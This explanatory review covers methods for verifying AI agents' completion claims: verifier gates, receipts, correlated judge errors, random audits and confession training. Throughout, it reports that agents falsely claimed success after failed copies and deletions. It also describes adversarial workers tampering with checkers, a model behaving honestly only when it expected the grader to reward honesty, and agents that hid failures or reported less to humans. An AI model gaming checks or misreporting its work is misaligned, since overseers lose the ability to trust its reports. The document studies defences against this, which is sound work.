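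The bottom row of the table is less informative than it looks, because that gate accepted a change only if the simulator's count rose and so could not make an error by the simulator's standard. The simulator also rewarded removing email verification, a change that might bring a real business worthless sign-ups. The experiment used one agent model and three runs per condition, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The researchers' draft plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect as false progress. They disclose that they later included harmful changes as well. Without that amendment, the three conditions would not have differed on this measure.

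In a further trial, the simulator's gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected" instead of telling the agent how many sign-ups a change had gained or lost. The final result was almost the same, at 110 sign-ups compared with 113 when the agent saw the counts. With three runs this is only a hint, but it suggests that a gate can sometimes withhold its measurements, to help keep hidden tests from leaking, without making the loop much less effective.

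Asking the agent to be more self-critical does not reliably help. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint with SpecBench, agents optimised small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers counted speed-ups that appeared in isolation but not in a full workload. The share of tasks with apparent success exceeded the share with real success by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. When the agent had to review its work after each apparent improvement, the share of optimisations with only apparent gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of ten algorithm problems, that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same review.

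Park and Choi also describe a deployed system in which a directing agent assigned work to other agents for a consumer website. Over six weeks it ran 61 cycles and accepted all 57 that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or did not grow. A cycle counted as successful if it produced a new way of analysing the problem, so even the system's observation that the site was stagnating counted as a success. After the operators tied acceptance to results outside the system, the next cycles turned from analysis to releasing changes. This is a single case without a comparison, so other causes are possible, but it is a rare record of a multi-agent loop that met its internal measures of progress without any improvement in external results.

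## Checking the result outside the agent's control

A pipeline can have a separate program, rather than the agent, decide whether a task is complete by checking the result. When Orzechowski and colleagues did this on their file-copying task, the program accepted 109 of 112 copies as complete, and later observations contradicted none of those decisions. A program that relied on the agents' reports would have accepted nearly every copy that missed the deadline.

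*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) says that the dominant agent frameworks still let the agent decide whether its task is complete. It cites the documentation of an agent harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026, which describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

### From a goal to a verdict

Orzechowski and colleagues call their method an execution-grounded completion contract. It has five steps:

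1. Before the agent receives the task, an operator fixes the condition that will count as success, a deadline and a recovery plan. The operator can be a person or a program, but the agent never writes the condition.
2. While the agent works, a separate program called the verifier reads the state of the service at regular intervals until the deadline. It has read-only access, and its readings never enter the agent's context.
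3. The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Fulfilled" means that a reading met the condition by the deadline, "violated" means that the readings were usable but did not show the condition in time, and "not determined" means that the verifier could not read enough to decide.
4. The gate releases the agent's completion report only after a "fulfilled" verdict.
5. After any other verdict, the system looks at what went wrong. It restarts the agent if the agent never gave a valid instruction, waits if the service was slow, and does both if both fell short. If the evidence doesn't settle the cause, it checks once more. After three rounds or 120 seconds, it stops and records the task as unverified.

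In some trials, the agent gave a storage site's display name instead of the internal identifier the service needed. The service accepted the call and its health indicators stayed green, but no file moved. The verifier found no valid transfer to the right site, so the system restarted the agent with the correct identifier and accepted the copy once the file had arrived.

For the invoice shop, the condition could be that the live site returns a known invoice to a test customer within ten minutes of the release. The mock could not have met this condition, because the test request goes to the real storage service.

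The evidence also has to match the condition. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes closing a task only when every required claim has a passing check for the current version of the work. It treats a local test, a successful build, a health check and a user trial as support for different claims, so the shop's health check could not serve as evidence that a customer's download worked.

The third verdict keeps a broken check from counting as a verdict on the work. *FinVerify* (2026), a design for checking financial agents, goes further and rejects a claim only if a deterministic check proves a violation. It abstains if a required check cannot finish or if the only evidence of a failure comes from a learned model. This distinction matters because an orchestrator should send rejected work back to the agent, whereas a service that the check cannot read needs repair.

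### Five acceptance rules on the same trials

The experiment used a live data service that connects independently managed storage sites. A change at one site takes time to reach another, so the service can accept an instruction well before the result is visible. Orzechowski and colleagues recorded 56 copying trials without a gate, then worked out what the decision would have been under each of five acceptance rules. In another 56 trials, they added a 35-second delay to the transfer so no copy could meet the 30-second deadline. In 56 more, the agents had to delete a file from every site.

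| Acceptance rule | Unmet copies accepted (of 23) | Met copies not accepted (of 33) | Delayed copies accepted (of 56) | Unmet deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports completion | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No call fails and no health alarm sounds | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A model judge approves the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
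| Readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains no errors because the researchers used that rule to define which tasks were met. It is a reference for the other four rows and does not measure how often the verifier might be wrong.

Monitoring calls and health did worst when the transfer was slow, because every component was working and only the file was missing. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the agent's actions and final answer but not the state of the service. It was far stricter than the judges in Advani's tests and rejected most of the finished copies along with the unfinished ones. Four of those 20 rejections were outputs that the software could not parse. On the deletion task, the judge accepted nothing, including the 40 deletions that had succeeded, and it returned "not determined" in 44 of the 56 trials. Its perfect record of never accepting a failed deletion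 is therefore of no use to a pipeline that has to complete tasks.

A single reading of the state was almost as good as the full series for copies, but it accepted 9 of the 16 unmet deletions (56%). A single reading can pass a task that the verifier rejected only if it comes after the deadline, tests less than the whole condition, or falls between the verifier's readings. The researchers do not report how many of the nine cases fit each explanation. Deletion does have a stricter condition, since the file's path must be gone and no site may still hold any of its data. A pipeline that checks only once can therefore get very different results from two tasks on the same service.

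The number of copies that count as unmet depends partly on the deadline. It would have been 32 with a limit of 25 seconds and 20 with a limit of 40 seconds. In 19 of the trials the file never arrived, because the agent had not started a transfer or had sent the file to the wrong place, so those copies would count as unmet under any deadline.

### Why the agents' own checks did not prevent false reports

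Agents had looked at the state of the service before 20 of the 21 false reports on the copying task.

| What the agent's check had shown | False reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing at the target site | 6 |
| The service had accepted the transfer job, but the target held zero bytes | 5 |
| The file had arrived, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The folder containing the file had a size above zero | 4 |
| The agent made no check | 1 |

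The five late arrivals are the most forgivable, because the original prompt did not state the deadline. These agents seem to have reported a copy that really existed. (Another count in the paper finds four late arrivals.) Without them, 16 false reports remain.

In nine cases the agent relied on the wrong signal, such as an accepted job, which shows only that a transfer may happen, or a folder size above zero, which can come from other files in the folder. In six more cases the agent checked the right place, found nothing there and reported completion anyway. An instruction to check before reporting would have added a check in only one of the 21 cases. The agent had also checked before each of the 12 false reports of deletion.

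The agents may not have known what counted as done. To test this, Orzechowski and colleagues ran another 56 trials with the original prompt and, on the same day, 56 with an expanded prompt. The expanded prompt also gave the exact target, condition and deadline, and told the agent to keep checking until the copy succeeded or time ran out.

| | Original prompt | Prompt with the full condition |
|---|---|---|
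| Transfers sent to the wrong target | 10 | 0 |
| Transfers never started | 11 | 5 |
| Unmet tasks | 23 | 8 |
| Unmet tasks that the agent reported as complete | 23 | 6 |

The extra information made the agents much better at the task. It gave them the correct identifier, which eliminated one kind of mistake. But when they still failed, they usually reported success, even though they now had the exact test to apply. If a gate had relied on their reports, its false-accept rate would have fallen only from 100% to 75%, and the 75% figure is very uncertain because it is based on eight failures.

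A downstream agent would still benefit. If the agents reported every copy that did arrive in time, the share of true completion reports would rise from 59% (33 of 56) to 89% (48 of 54), mostly because there would be fewer failures that agents could misreport. It makes sense to give the agent the condition, which improves the work, and also to keep the decision outside its control, which catches the remaining failures.

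### What happened when the verdict decided

The researchers then ran new trials in which the gate withheld each report until the verifier had seen the required state.

| Outcome of copying trials | Normal transfer | Delayed transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Met on the first attempt | 27 | 0 |
| Met after recovery | 29 | 53 |
| Stopped as unverified | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 56 | 56 |

Later observations contradicted none of the 109 admitted copies, but the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate still extends to 3.4%. All 50 gated deletions also received a "fulfilled" verdict that no later observation contradicted, which gives an upper limit of 7.1%. Six more deletion trials were excluded because the set-up had not produced the two copies of the file that the agent was supposed to delete.

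These later observations tested the same condition as the gate, so they could reveal a file that appeared and then vanished, but not a file of the right length with the wrong contents. The result is good evidence that the gate applied its condition consistently, but not that the condition captured everything the user wanted.

The gate did not make slow copies arrive on time. Every first attempt under the delay missed its deadline, and the record still shows the miss after a successful recovery. That history may matter to the next stage if the lateness itself has consequences.

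Choosing the right kind of recovery mattered. Restarting the agent rescued 16 of the 29 normal trials that needed recovery, and the other 13 needed only another check. If the system had only waited, it would have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal trials, because waiting cannot complete a transfer that nobody started. If it had always restarted the agent, the restart would have been unnecessary in the 13 trials that needed only another check and in 39 of the delayed trials.

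The system's diagnoses of why a task failed were less certain than its checks of whether the task was complete. In the ungated trials with the delay, it had enough evidence to detect the slow service in 37 of 55 cases and was right in all 37. In the other 18, the agent had given no valid instruction, so there was no transfer for the service to delay. In the trials without the delay, its diagnosis matched the researchers' blind assessment in 28 of 39 failures. A wrong diagnosis can waste a recovery round, but it cannot cause unfinished work to be accepted, because the verifier has to check the result again.

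The gate increased spending modestly, by 5% to 17%, on the only two of the seven models that had directly billed charges.

| Eight trials each | Without gate | With gate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, normal transfer | $0.25 | $0.28 | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, delayed transfer | $0.33 | $0.35 | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, normal transfer | $1.57 | $1.84 | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, delayed transfer | $1.88 | $2.06 | 9.7% |

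Sonnet 5 completed five of eight normal copies in time without the gate and all eight eventually with it, so spending per completed copy fell from about 31 cents to about 23. This comparison slightly favors the gate, because all eight gated copies missed a deadline and needed recovery. The live service also varied between sets of trials, and sets of eight are small. The spending figures exclude the storage service and the verifier, though the verifier used only about a third of one processor core with 100 contracts open at once.

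### What lies outside the condition

A contract guarantees only what its condition states. The copying condition compared the file's size with the expected number of bytes, so it would have passed a corrupted file of the right size, or an agent that copied the file correctly but damaged another one. An operator can add a checksum (a short value calculated from a file's contents) or a rule about side effects, but then the verifier must be able to read more of the system.

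A check at the end also comes too late to prevent a harmful action, so a pipeline needs limits on tool calls as well as a completion gate. The agents attempted 117 calls to tools outside the set for their task, and a separate control blocked all 117. Of these calls, 64 were to an operation that offered another way to place files.

The trial covered two tasks on one service. The researchers injected only one kind of fault, and only into copying. A model could turn all 112 goals into the correct contracts, but the goals followed fixed templates, which made this much easier than deriving a condition from a vague request. The method also depends on timely access to a trustworthy record of the service's state, which many kinds of work do not have.

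The study did not cover agents that try to evade the check. The researchers designed the contract for agents that make mistakes, and an agent trying to meet a byte count without copying the file might well find a way.

Each trial had one agent and one gate. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that a pipeline could require a "fulfilled" verdict before each new stage. They did not test this, and they note that it would raise new problems, such as how to divide a deadline between stages and undo work already in progress. It is also unknown whether agents would report more carefully if they knew about the verifier, though the 3% false-success rate in Advani's telecom tasks might suggest they would.

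### Two other designs

Two other projects separate doing the work from deciding whether it is complete. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a gate inside a working multi-agent system. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove general properties of such gates and measure how often their own gates are wrong.

| | Orzechowski and colleagues | Nguyen and Tran | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
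|---|---|---|---|
| What the gate reads | The live state of the service | Records of the claim, the evidence and the task | The files that the agent produced |
| What the paper proves | No theorems | No theorems | Runs end, and every "done" has a gate's approval behind it |
| What it takes for granted | The condition captures the goal | The recorded evidence is sound | The gates judge correctly |
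| False accepts by the gate | None of 109 admitted copies contradicted by later readings | Not measured | 0 of 209 on an old test set, 14 of 60 on a new one |

In Nguyen and Tran's system, a worker can propose that its task is complete, but a read-only verifier decides. The verifier accepts the claim only if eleven conditions all hold. For example, the claim must describe the work as done rather than partly done, the evidence must meet a minimum standard, the facts behind it must be current, and nobody may have an open veto. If anything is missing or ambiguous, the task stays open. The verifier may not repair the work, because the log would not show whether work had passed as submitted or been fixed by the verifier.

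This procedure is stricter than those in most pipelines, but the verifier reads records, and the worker can supply both the claim and the evidence in them. A well-documented false claim could presumably meet all eleven conditions.

The published numbers don't show how often that happens. Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) ended in success, but Nguyen and Tran warn that this is not a rate of successful tasks. Almost all the events came from tests, drills and other artificial runs. Only 17 came from production, and the verifier admitted nine of those and blocked eight. Nobody compared the verdicts with the true state of the work or ran the same system without the gate. The paper supports little beyond the claim that such a gate leaves a record people can inspect.

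The system also ran a second, rule-based checker, which Nguyen and Tran sensibly limited to an advisory role. It flagged 518 of 2,044 cases and was right about two. Those were the only two blocked cases in the data, so a checker that never flagged anything would have made two errors instead of 516.

### What a proof about a gate can guarantee

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a bounded loop as having a worker, a gate and a budget. The worker is not allowed to write to the files containing the gate's code and reference data, and the gate never reads the worker's account of its own work. Several loops can form a pipeline, in which a failure at a late stage can send work back to an earlier one.

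Their first main theorem is that such a pipeline always stops. If stage v may make m_v attempts and the whole pipeline may send work back R times, the total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1) × Σ m_v

where the sum runs over all the stages. With three stages of up to four attempts each and two rounds of repair, the limit is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts, and an operator can calculate it before the run. The limit on repairs has to cover the pipeline as a whole. If each stage had its own, two stages could go on sending work back to each other. The theorem assumes that every single call to a worker or gate ends and that no stage is waiting for a human.

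The second theorem is that if the pipeline reports "done", the log contains a gate's approval for every stage. The proof follows the program's control flow. Only one line can produce "done", and its condition is the gate's verdict. The worker's claim appears in no condition, so a worker cannot bypass the gate by claiming success.

Neither theorem shows that the approval was deserved, since a gate that approves everything satisfies both. The same model may also write both the gate and the work, and then the gate may miss what the worker missed.

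A proof applies to the software only if the software matches what the proof assumes. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that later edits to the log would be detectable because each entry would contain a digest of the previous one. They then found that their program had not been writing these digests, and that nobody had noticed for four releases.

The researchers tested some deliberate evasion. Their adversarial workers claimed completion without doing anything, altered the checker, changed which tests would run, or deleted the work. The design stops the first three regardless of how good the gate is. Whether it stops a worker from deleting the work depends on what the gate requires of the worker's files, because the worker is allowed to change them.

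### Gates that approve missing work

Bhardwaj and colleagues published a catalogue of loops in which one gate was meant to confirm that a set of accounts balanced and that every transaction had a category. An empty set of accounts met both requirements, so a worker could pass by deleting the transactions. The instructions forbade this, but the gate did not check for deletions. Each test was correct, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

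To look for such errors, the researchers took finished work that the gates had accepted and damaged it in known ways, so they could count false accepts directly. Mechanical edits produced 171 of the bad versions. Models that had seen a task's purpose but not its gate wrote another 38, for example by deleting an item that needed correcting. The search found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review.

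After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 bad versions, which puts the false-accept rate below 1.8% with 95% confidence. But the same versions had guided the repairs, so the researchers froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure and removed its content.

| | Test set that guided the repairs | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Bad versions accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
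| Good versions rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

Three of the gates approved legal documents that had all the required headings but no text under them. The researchers had already fixed this fault in a gate for another type of document, but had not looked for it in similar gates. The new damage targets one kind of weakness, so the 23.3% figure does not estimate how often these gates would accept an agent's ordinary mistakes. It does show that a gate that catches every familiar error can still do poorly on a new kind. Anyone who relies on a gate should test it on bad work that was not used to design it.

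The tests also exposed a misuse of the third verdict, "could not judge". At one stage, 24 checkers returned it when the worker's file was empty or malformed. This removed 84 of 233 test cases from the calculation and made the error rate on the rest look perfect. Bhardwaj and colleagues now allow that verdict only if someone called the gate incorrectly or if a file the worker may not change is missing or unreadable. A broken file from the worker counts as a rejection, which lets the worker try again.

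A rejection can also mislead, because the agent may have done the work. In an early comparison of four agent tools, one reported creating and verifying its file but failed every task at the gate because it had saved the file in a folder that the gate did not read. The rejection was correct, since the file was not in the required place, but the researchers traced the failure to their own configuration. After they corrected it, all four tools passed all four tasks on the first attempt.

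Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that adding a model judge to a deterministic gate, so that work must pass both, cannot raise the false-accept rate or lower the false-reject rate, because anything the pair accepts has also passed the original gate. A poor judge can raise the false-reject rate a great deal. If the copying experiment had required approval from its transcript judge as well as the verifier, the pair would have rejected 20 of the 33 copies that arrived in time.

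## Checking work that no program can verify

A byte count can show whether a file arrived, but no similar check can show whether a security assessment is correct. Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent to assess the 200 files of a payments service, and the subagent replies, "I examined every file and found no serious flaws." A tool log can confirm or contradict the claim that it examined every file, but it can't show whether the code has serious flaws. If a program could show that, the assessment would have been unnecessary. Similarly, software can confirm that the papers cited in a literature review exist, but not that the review found the papers that matter.

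Developers can still make false reports easier to expose or less worthwhile. Most evidence on how well this works comes from single agents, panels of judge models and simulations, so applying it to a chain of agents is largely inference.

### Claims with receipts

A report can link each claim to the tool record behind it so that a reviewer or downstream agent can open the record. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a strict version of this in *Actions with Receipts*. For each claim, a program records where the claim appears in the agent's answer, which passage of which version of the source it relies on, and the sequence of events that led to the answer. The program then calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any of this information changes.

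The digest helps a verifier detect when a genuine receipt has been moved to a different claim. A verifier caught only 18% of these moves with an ordinary citation and a separate log, but 99% with the digest. Across all kinds of substitution, the verifier caught 1,275 of 1,280 with the digest.

A valid receipt shows that the agent received a given passage before it made a given claim, but the passage may not support the claim. The verifier rejected all 144 tampered receipts. A simple test of support, which looks for shared words, accepted all 16 unsupported claims that the researchers had written to share words with the passage. A stricter test, which also compares numbers and names and looks for contradictions, still accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a separate set, and 9% when the errors were of an unfamiliar kind.

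Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how agents can mistake a record of something for evidence that it exists. In a public experiment where several agents shared a file system, one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The others concluded that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all switched to recovering it, even though humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. Checking that a link to the file worked would not have caught the mistake.

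Receipts are also weak evidence of the quality of the work. In the reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents that had read all the evidence for a planted defect still failed to report it about one time in six. So even if a log showed that the subagent had opened all 200 files, there would still be considerable doubt about the claim of "no serious flaws".

That claim cannot be linked to a passage because it is about something the agent did not find. It depends on what the agent examined, and a reviewer can see what was skipped only by comparing the report with a list made beforehand. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) requires such a list, as well as a sufficient record for each claim. In a test on 30 new transactions, the method distinguished complete evidence from a missing final record and from evidence that the verifier could not open. For the payments service, the orchestrator could set the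 list of 200 files before the work starts and require an entry for each one, even if the entry is "not examined".

All of this depends on the log being accurate. Hu and colleagues trust the program that records the agent's actions, and a digest protects a false entry as well as a true one. The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident are a good reason to keep the log where the agent cannot write to it.

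### Several checks and the errors they share

If no single check is reliable, a pipeline can use several. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a bound for this. If check k catches a false claim with probability s_k, and there are K checks, the "gaming rate" is at most

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

If three checks each catch 60% of false claims and err independently, 6.4% of false claims get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But 40% get through, the same as with one check, if all three miss the same claims.

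Su also assumes that the penalty for a caught false claim is at least as large as what the agent stood to gain, and that an uncaught false claim earns the same reward as a true one. Even under these assumptions, the proof limits only the share of claims that are false and escape every check, not the gaming rate, which Su defines as the share of claimed successes that are false. Most accepted reports could therefore still be false on tasks that the agent rarely completes.

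Su's experiments do not test the bound on agents that make false claims. In 240 runs with real models, at most 1.7% of runs in any condition contained a false claim. In a simulation, basing the review on one measure instead of several raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%.

Judge models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ the correlation:

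k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Adding judges would hardly help, because the formula never gives more than 1/ρ votes, or about 2.6 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for judges with positively correlated errors. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included questions on which they disagreed, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible interpretations.

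The pattern also appears on questions with less debatable answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Using judges from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

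*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measures how often judges accept false claims, which is closer to the situation of a gate. Three small models judged factual claims in which the researchers had altered a number or a name. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by a factor of 3 for altered numbers and 18 for altered names. When the judges also received a trusted reference text, no false claim was accepted by all three. The new evidence helped this panel, whereas another opinion might not have. In a security assessment, the linked records could serve as the reference, although they are less trustworthy if the agent chose them.

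Many review systems send a case to a person only when the judges disagree. This rule can't catch an error that all the judges make, so people also need to review some of the unanimous approvals.

For correlations between 0 and 1, Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, offers a formula. Han assumes that false claims vary in how easily they fool a check, and describes this variation with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The share that escapes k checks is the product of

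(a + j) / (a + b + j) for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

where a/(a + b) is the share that escapes one check, and 1/(a + b + 1) is the correlation. The table applies this to checks that each catch 60%.

| Number of checks | Independent | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.4 | All miss the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4% | 7% | 40% |

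When checks have a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli and Zhou and Lin measured, ten of them do slightly worse than three independent ones. The claims that survive the first check are mostly the deceptive ones, so each later check catches a smaller share of what reaches it. Extra checks also reject more good work. If each of ten independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of good work, only about 60% of it passes all ten.

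Han recommends varying the checks by model family, type or source of evidence. For the payments service, one check could compare the log with the file list, another could plant a few known flaws and see whether the subagent reports them, and a person could reread some of the riskiest files. These checks would probably share fewer errors than three judge models reading the same report, though none of these studies measured such a combination.

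### Random audits

A thorough check of an assessment can take as long as the assessment itself, so an operator may prefer to check only a random sample and penalise false reports. Let q be the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit exposes a false report, g the gain from a false report that nobody exposes, and P the agent's total loss if someone does, including the gain it forfeits. On average, a false report earns g − qdP, so it does not pay if

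qdP > g

The expected penalty for a false report must exceed the gain, g. The expected penalty is the penalty for an exposed report, P, multiplied by the chance of exposure, qd. If the operator audits 10% of reports and exposes 60% of the false ones it audits, qd is 0.06 and P must be more than about 17 times g. If the operator only rejects exposed reports, P equals g, which can't meet the condition even if every false report is exposed. Su's assumption that the penalty offsets the gain is also too weak when audits are rare. If the agent loses the gain and is penalized by the same amount again, P is 2g, and audits must expose more than half of all false reports.

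A very large penalty will sometimes fall on an honest agent, because auditors of this kind of work can mistake an honest report for a false one. The operator can instead lower g, the gain from a false report, by giving more credit for an honest report such as "I examined 120 of the 200 files". That gain is the difference between what the false report earns and what the honest one would have earned.

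Receipts make audits faster because an auditor can check a few claims at random by opening their records. If 20 of a report's 200 claims are false, checking ten gives a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only two are false, the chance is about 10%. So spot checks are much better at catching habitual overclaiming than a single false claim, even one about the most important file.

It is less clear what counts as a penalty for a language model. During training, a penalty is a lower reward, which makes the penalised kind of output less likely. With the figures above, however, 94% of false reports would escape detection and earn the full reward. The model may also learn to be honest only where it expects an audit, much as the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise more often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Su's design chooses audits at random because an agent that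 games the system can work around audits it can predict.

In ordinary use, a penalty leaves the model's weights unchanged. Su writes, "We cannot pay a language model." The experiment with real models used the nearest substitute, a prompt saying that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With no other changes, verified success was 87% with this prompt and 90% with a neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt promised a reward for demonstrating success, so the experiment did not test a penalty for false reports.

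An operator can still withdraw an agent's permissions, give it less work or replace it. These measures protect the pipeline even if the agent does not respond to them, because they change which agent does the work. Making them matter to the agent could backfire. Su warns that an agent with something to lose from termination may learn to protect its position, and it could do that by hiding failures.

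### Rewarding honest reports

Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why training might not distinguish finishing the work from claiming to have finished. Evaluators may rate a report that admits partial coverage below one that claims to be complete, so training penalises the admission. Or training tasks may be so easy that models always do what they report, and the difference appears only when the work takes more effort. If the second explanation is right, honesty training needs tasks that the model can't finish, like the impossible ones OpenAI gave to gpt-5-thinking.

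In December 2025, OpenAI proposed a method called confessions. After answering, the model writes a second report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty and leaves the reward for the answer unchanged. The method tries to reduce g in the audit condition to zero. If admitting to a skipped file cannot lower the answer's reward, the model gains nothing by hiding the omission, and even a small chance of exposure should make honesty the better choice.

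That argument depends on a grader that can recognise an honest confession. The grader can check "I skipped 80 files" against a log, but it has much less evidence for checking "I read this file too quickly to rule out a flaw". A model might learn to write confessions that sound candid, perhaps by admitting small faults and leaving out the serious one. Rewarding the confession would then have the same weakness as rewarding the closing message.

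If a pipeline rejects all work that comes with an admission, it could also bring back the incentive to hide failures. The orchestrator could avoid this by treating the admission as a list of remaining work and sending the 80 files to another agent.

Training on a group's results can weaken reporting even when nobody rewards concealment. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), researchers trained agents together on collective rewards and tested them at intervals in scenarios that called for human oversight. The agents still recognised the problems and refused to sign off on unsafe products, but they reported to humans less often in two of the three scenarios where the researchers measured reporting. In one of these, a whistleblowing scenario, reporting was lowest at training steps 165 to 170 and returned to its step-50 level by step 190. The researchers hypothesise that reporting fell because training never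 rewarded the agents for telling anyone outside their group. These were reports of danger rather than of unfinished work, but a subagent that has learned to keep problems within its team might also leave them out of its final message.

### Questioning an agent's confidence

An orchestrator could ask the subagent how confident it is, but a confident mistake will usually come with a confident answer. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, get a second opinion from the probabilities that another model assigns to words. Commercial services often hide these probabilities for the agent's own model, so the researchers run an open model beside it. The second model reads the same request, tool descriptions and proposed action, and the method draws several scores from it:

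- the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the action is correct;
- how likely it finds the values in the action, such as an order number, either on their own or compared with how likely they would be without the user's request;
- whether it prefers the tool that the agent chose to similar ones.

With a large open model, the "yes" probability separated correct from incorrect work with an AUROC of 0.825 on 139 solutions to hard programming problems. The agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598, not far above chance. With a smaller open model, the advantage over the agent's own assessment averaged only 0.022 across five other datasets.

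The second model's probabilities seem to contain information that is lost when it states a score. Reading the same model's probability instead of asking it for a score from 0 to 100 raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. Running the agent again was a poor alternative for the most repetitive agents, which produced the same action 94% to 96% of the time. When agents received the score along with each tool result, their task completion rates rose by about 12 and 14 percentage points on two benchmarks.

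The method failed on tau2-bench, where most errors are omissions. This seriously limits its use for checking completion reports, because the second model scores actions the agent took, and a skipped file leaves no action to score. The researchers also chose only tasks with checkable answers, so we can only infer the method's value for an assessment or a literature review. For that kind of work, it would probably be most useful for choosing which findings a person should reread. Like any other model-based check, it could also make the same errors as the agent.

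### Agents with different owners

If the subagent belongs to a supplier, the customer may have no access to its log and no say in its training. Gradient Institute's study distinguishes three situations by who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules and infrastructure. In the third, agents interact in an open environment with no central authority. The study sets out a framework of risks and controls but does not measure how well the controls work.

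Under common rules, the customer and supplier can agree in advance on what evidence a report must contain. Gradient Institute's examples include disclosure and testing obligations, messages in a fixed format, shared monitoring data and a process for resolving disputes. An agreement can also make a penalty meaningful, because the supplier can lose money or future business even if the penalty has no effect on its agent.

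The evidence must come from a record that the supplier's agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that anyone who makes a claim about an agent first state the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. In its hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The paper narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, and requires a prior approval that names the recipient and the attachment.

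The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in the chat. The mail system's log shows that the email went out, but the approval server's log contains no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log has been lost, so the verdict is "undecidable" and the claim cannot count as supported. All three logs belong to the firm, and nobody outside it holds a copy of the digests that would expose later changes, so a customer would still have to trust the firm.

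In an open environment, an agent may be able to escape a penalty by returning under a new name. If it is caught, it then loses at most the gain from its false report plus what it spends on replacing its identity and reputation. With the audit figures used above, the replacement would have to cost nearly 16 times that gain to deter false reports. A good reputation may also be false, since one agent can register several identities that vouch for each other. Gradient Institute suggests limiting each person to one root credential and linking every agent to the person or organisation behind it, but the identity and reputation systems this requires are not yet widely established. Its other option is to trust no outside agent and restrict what one's own agent may do. A customer who does this would have to treat the supplier's "no serious flaws" as an unverified claim and repeat at least part of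 the assessment.
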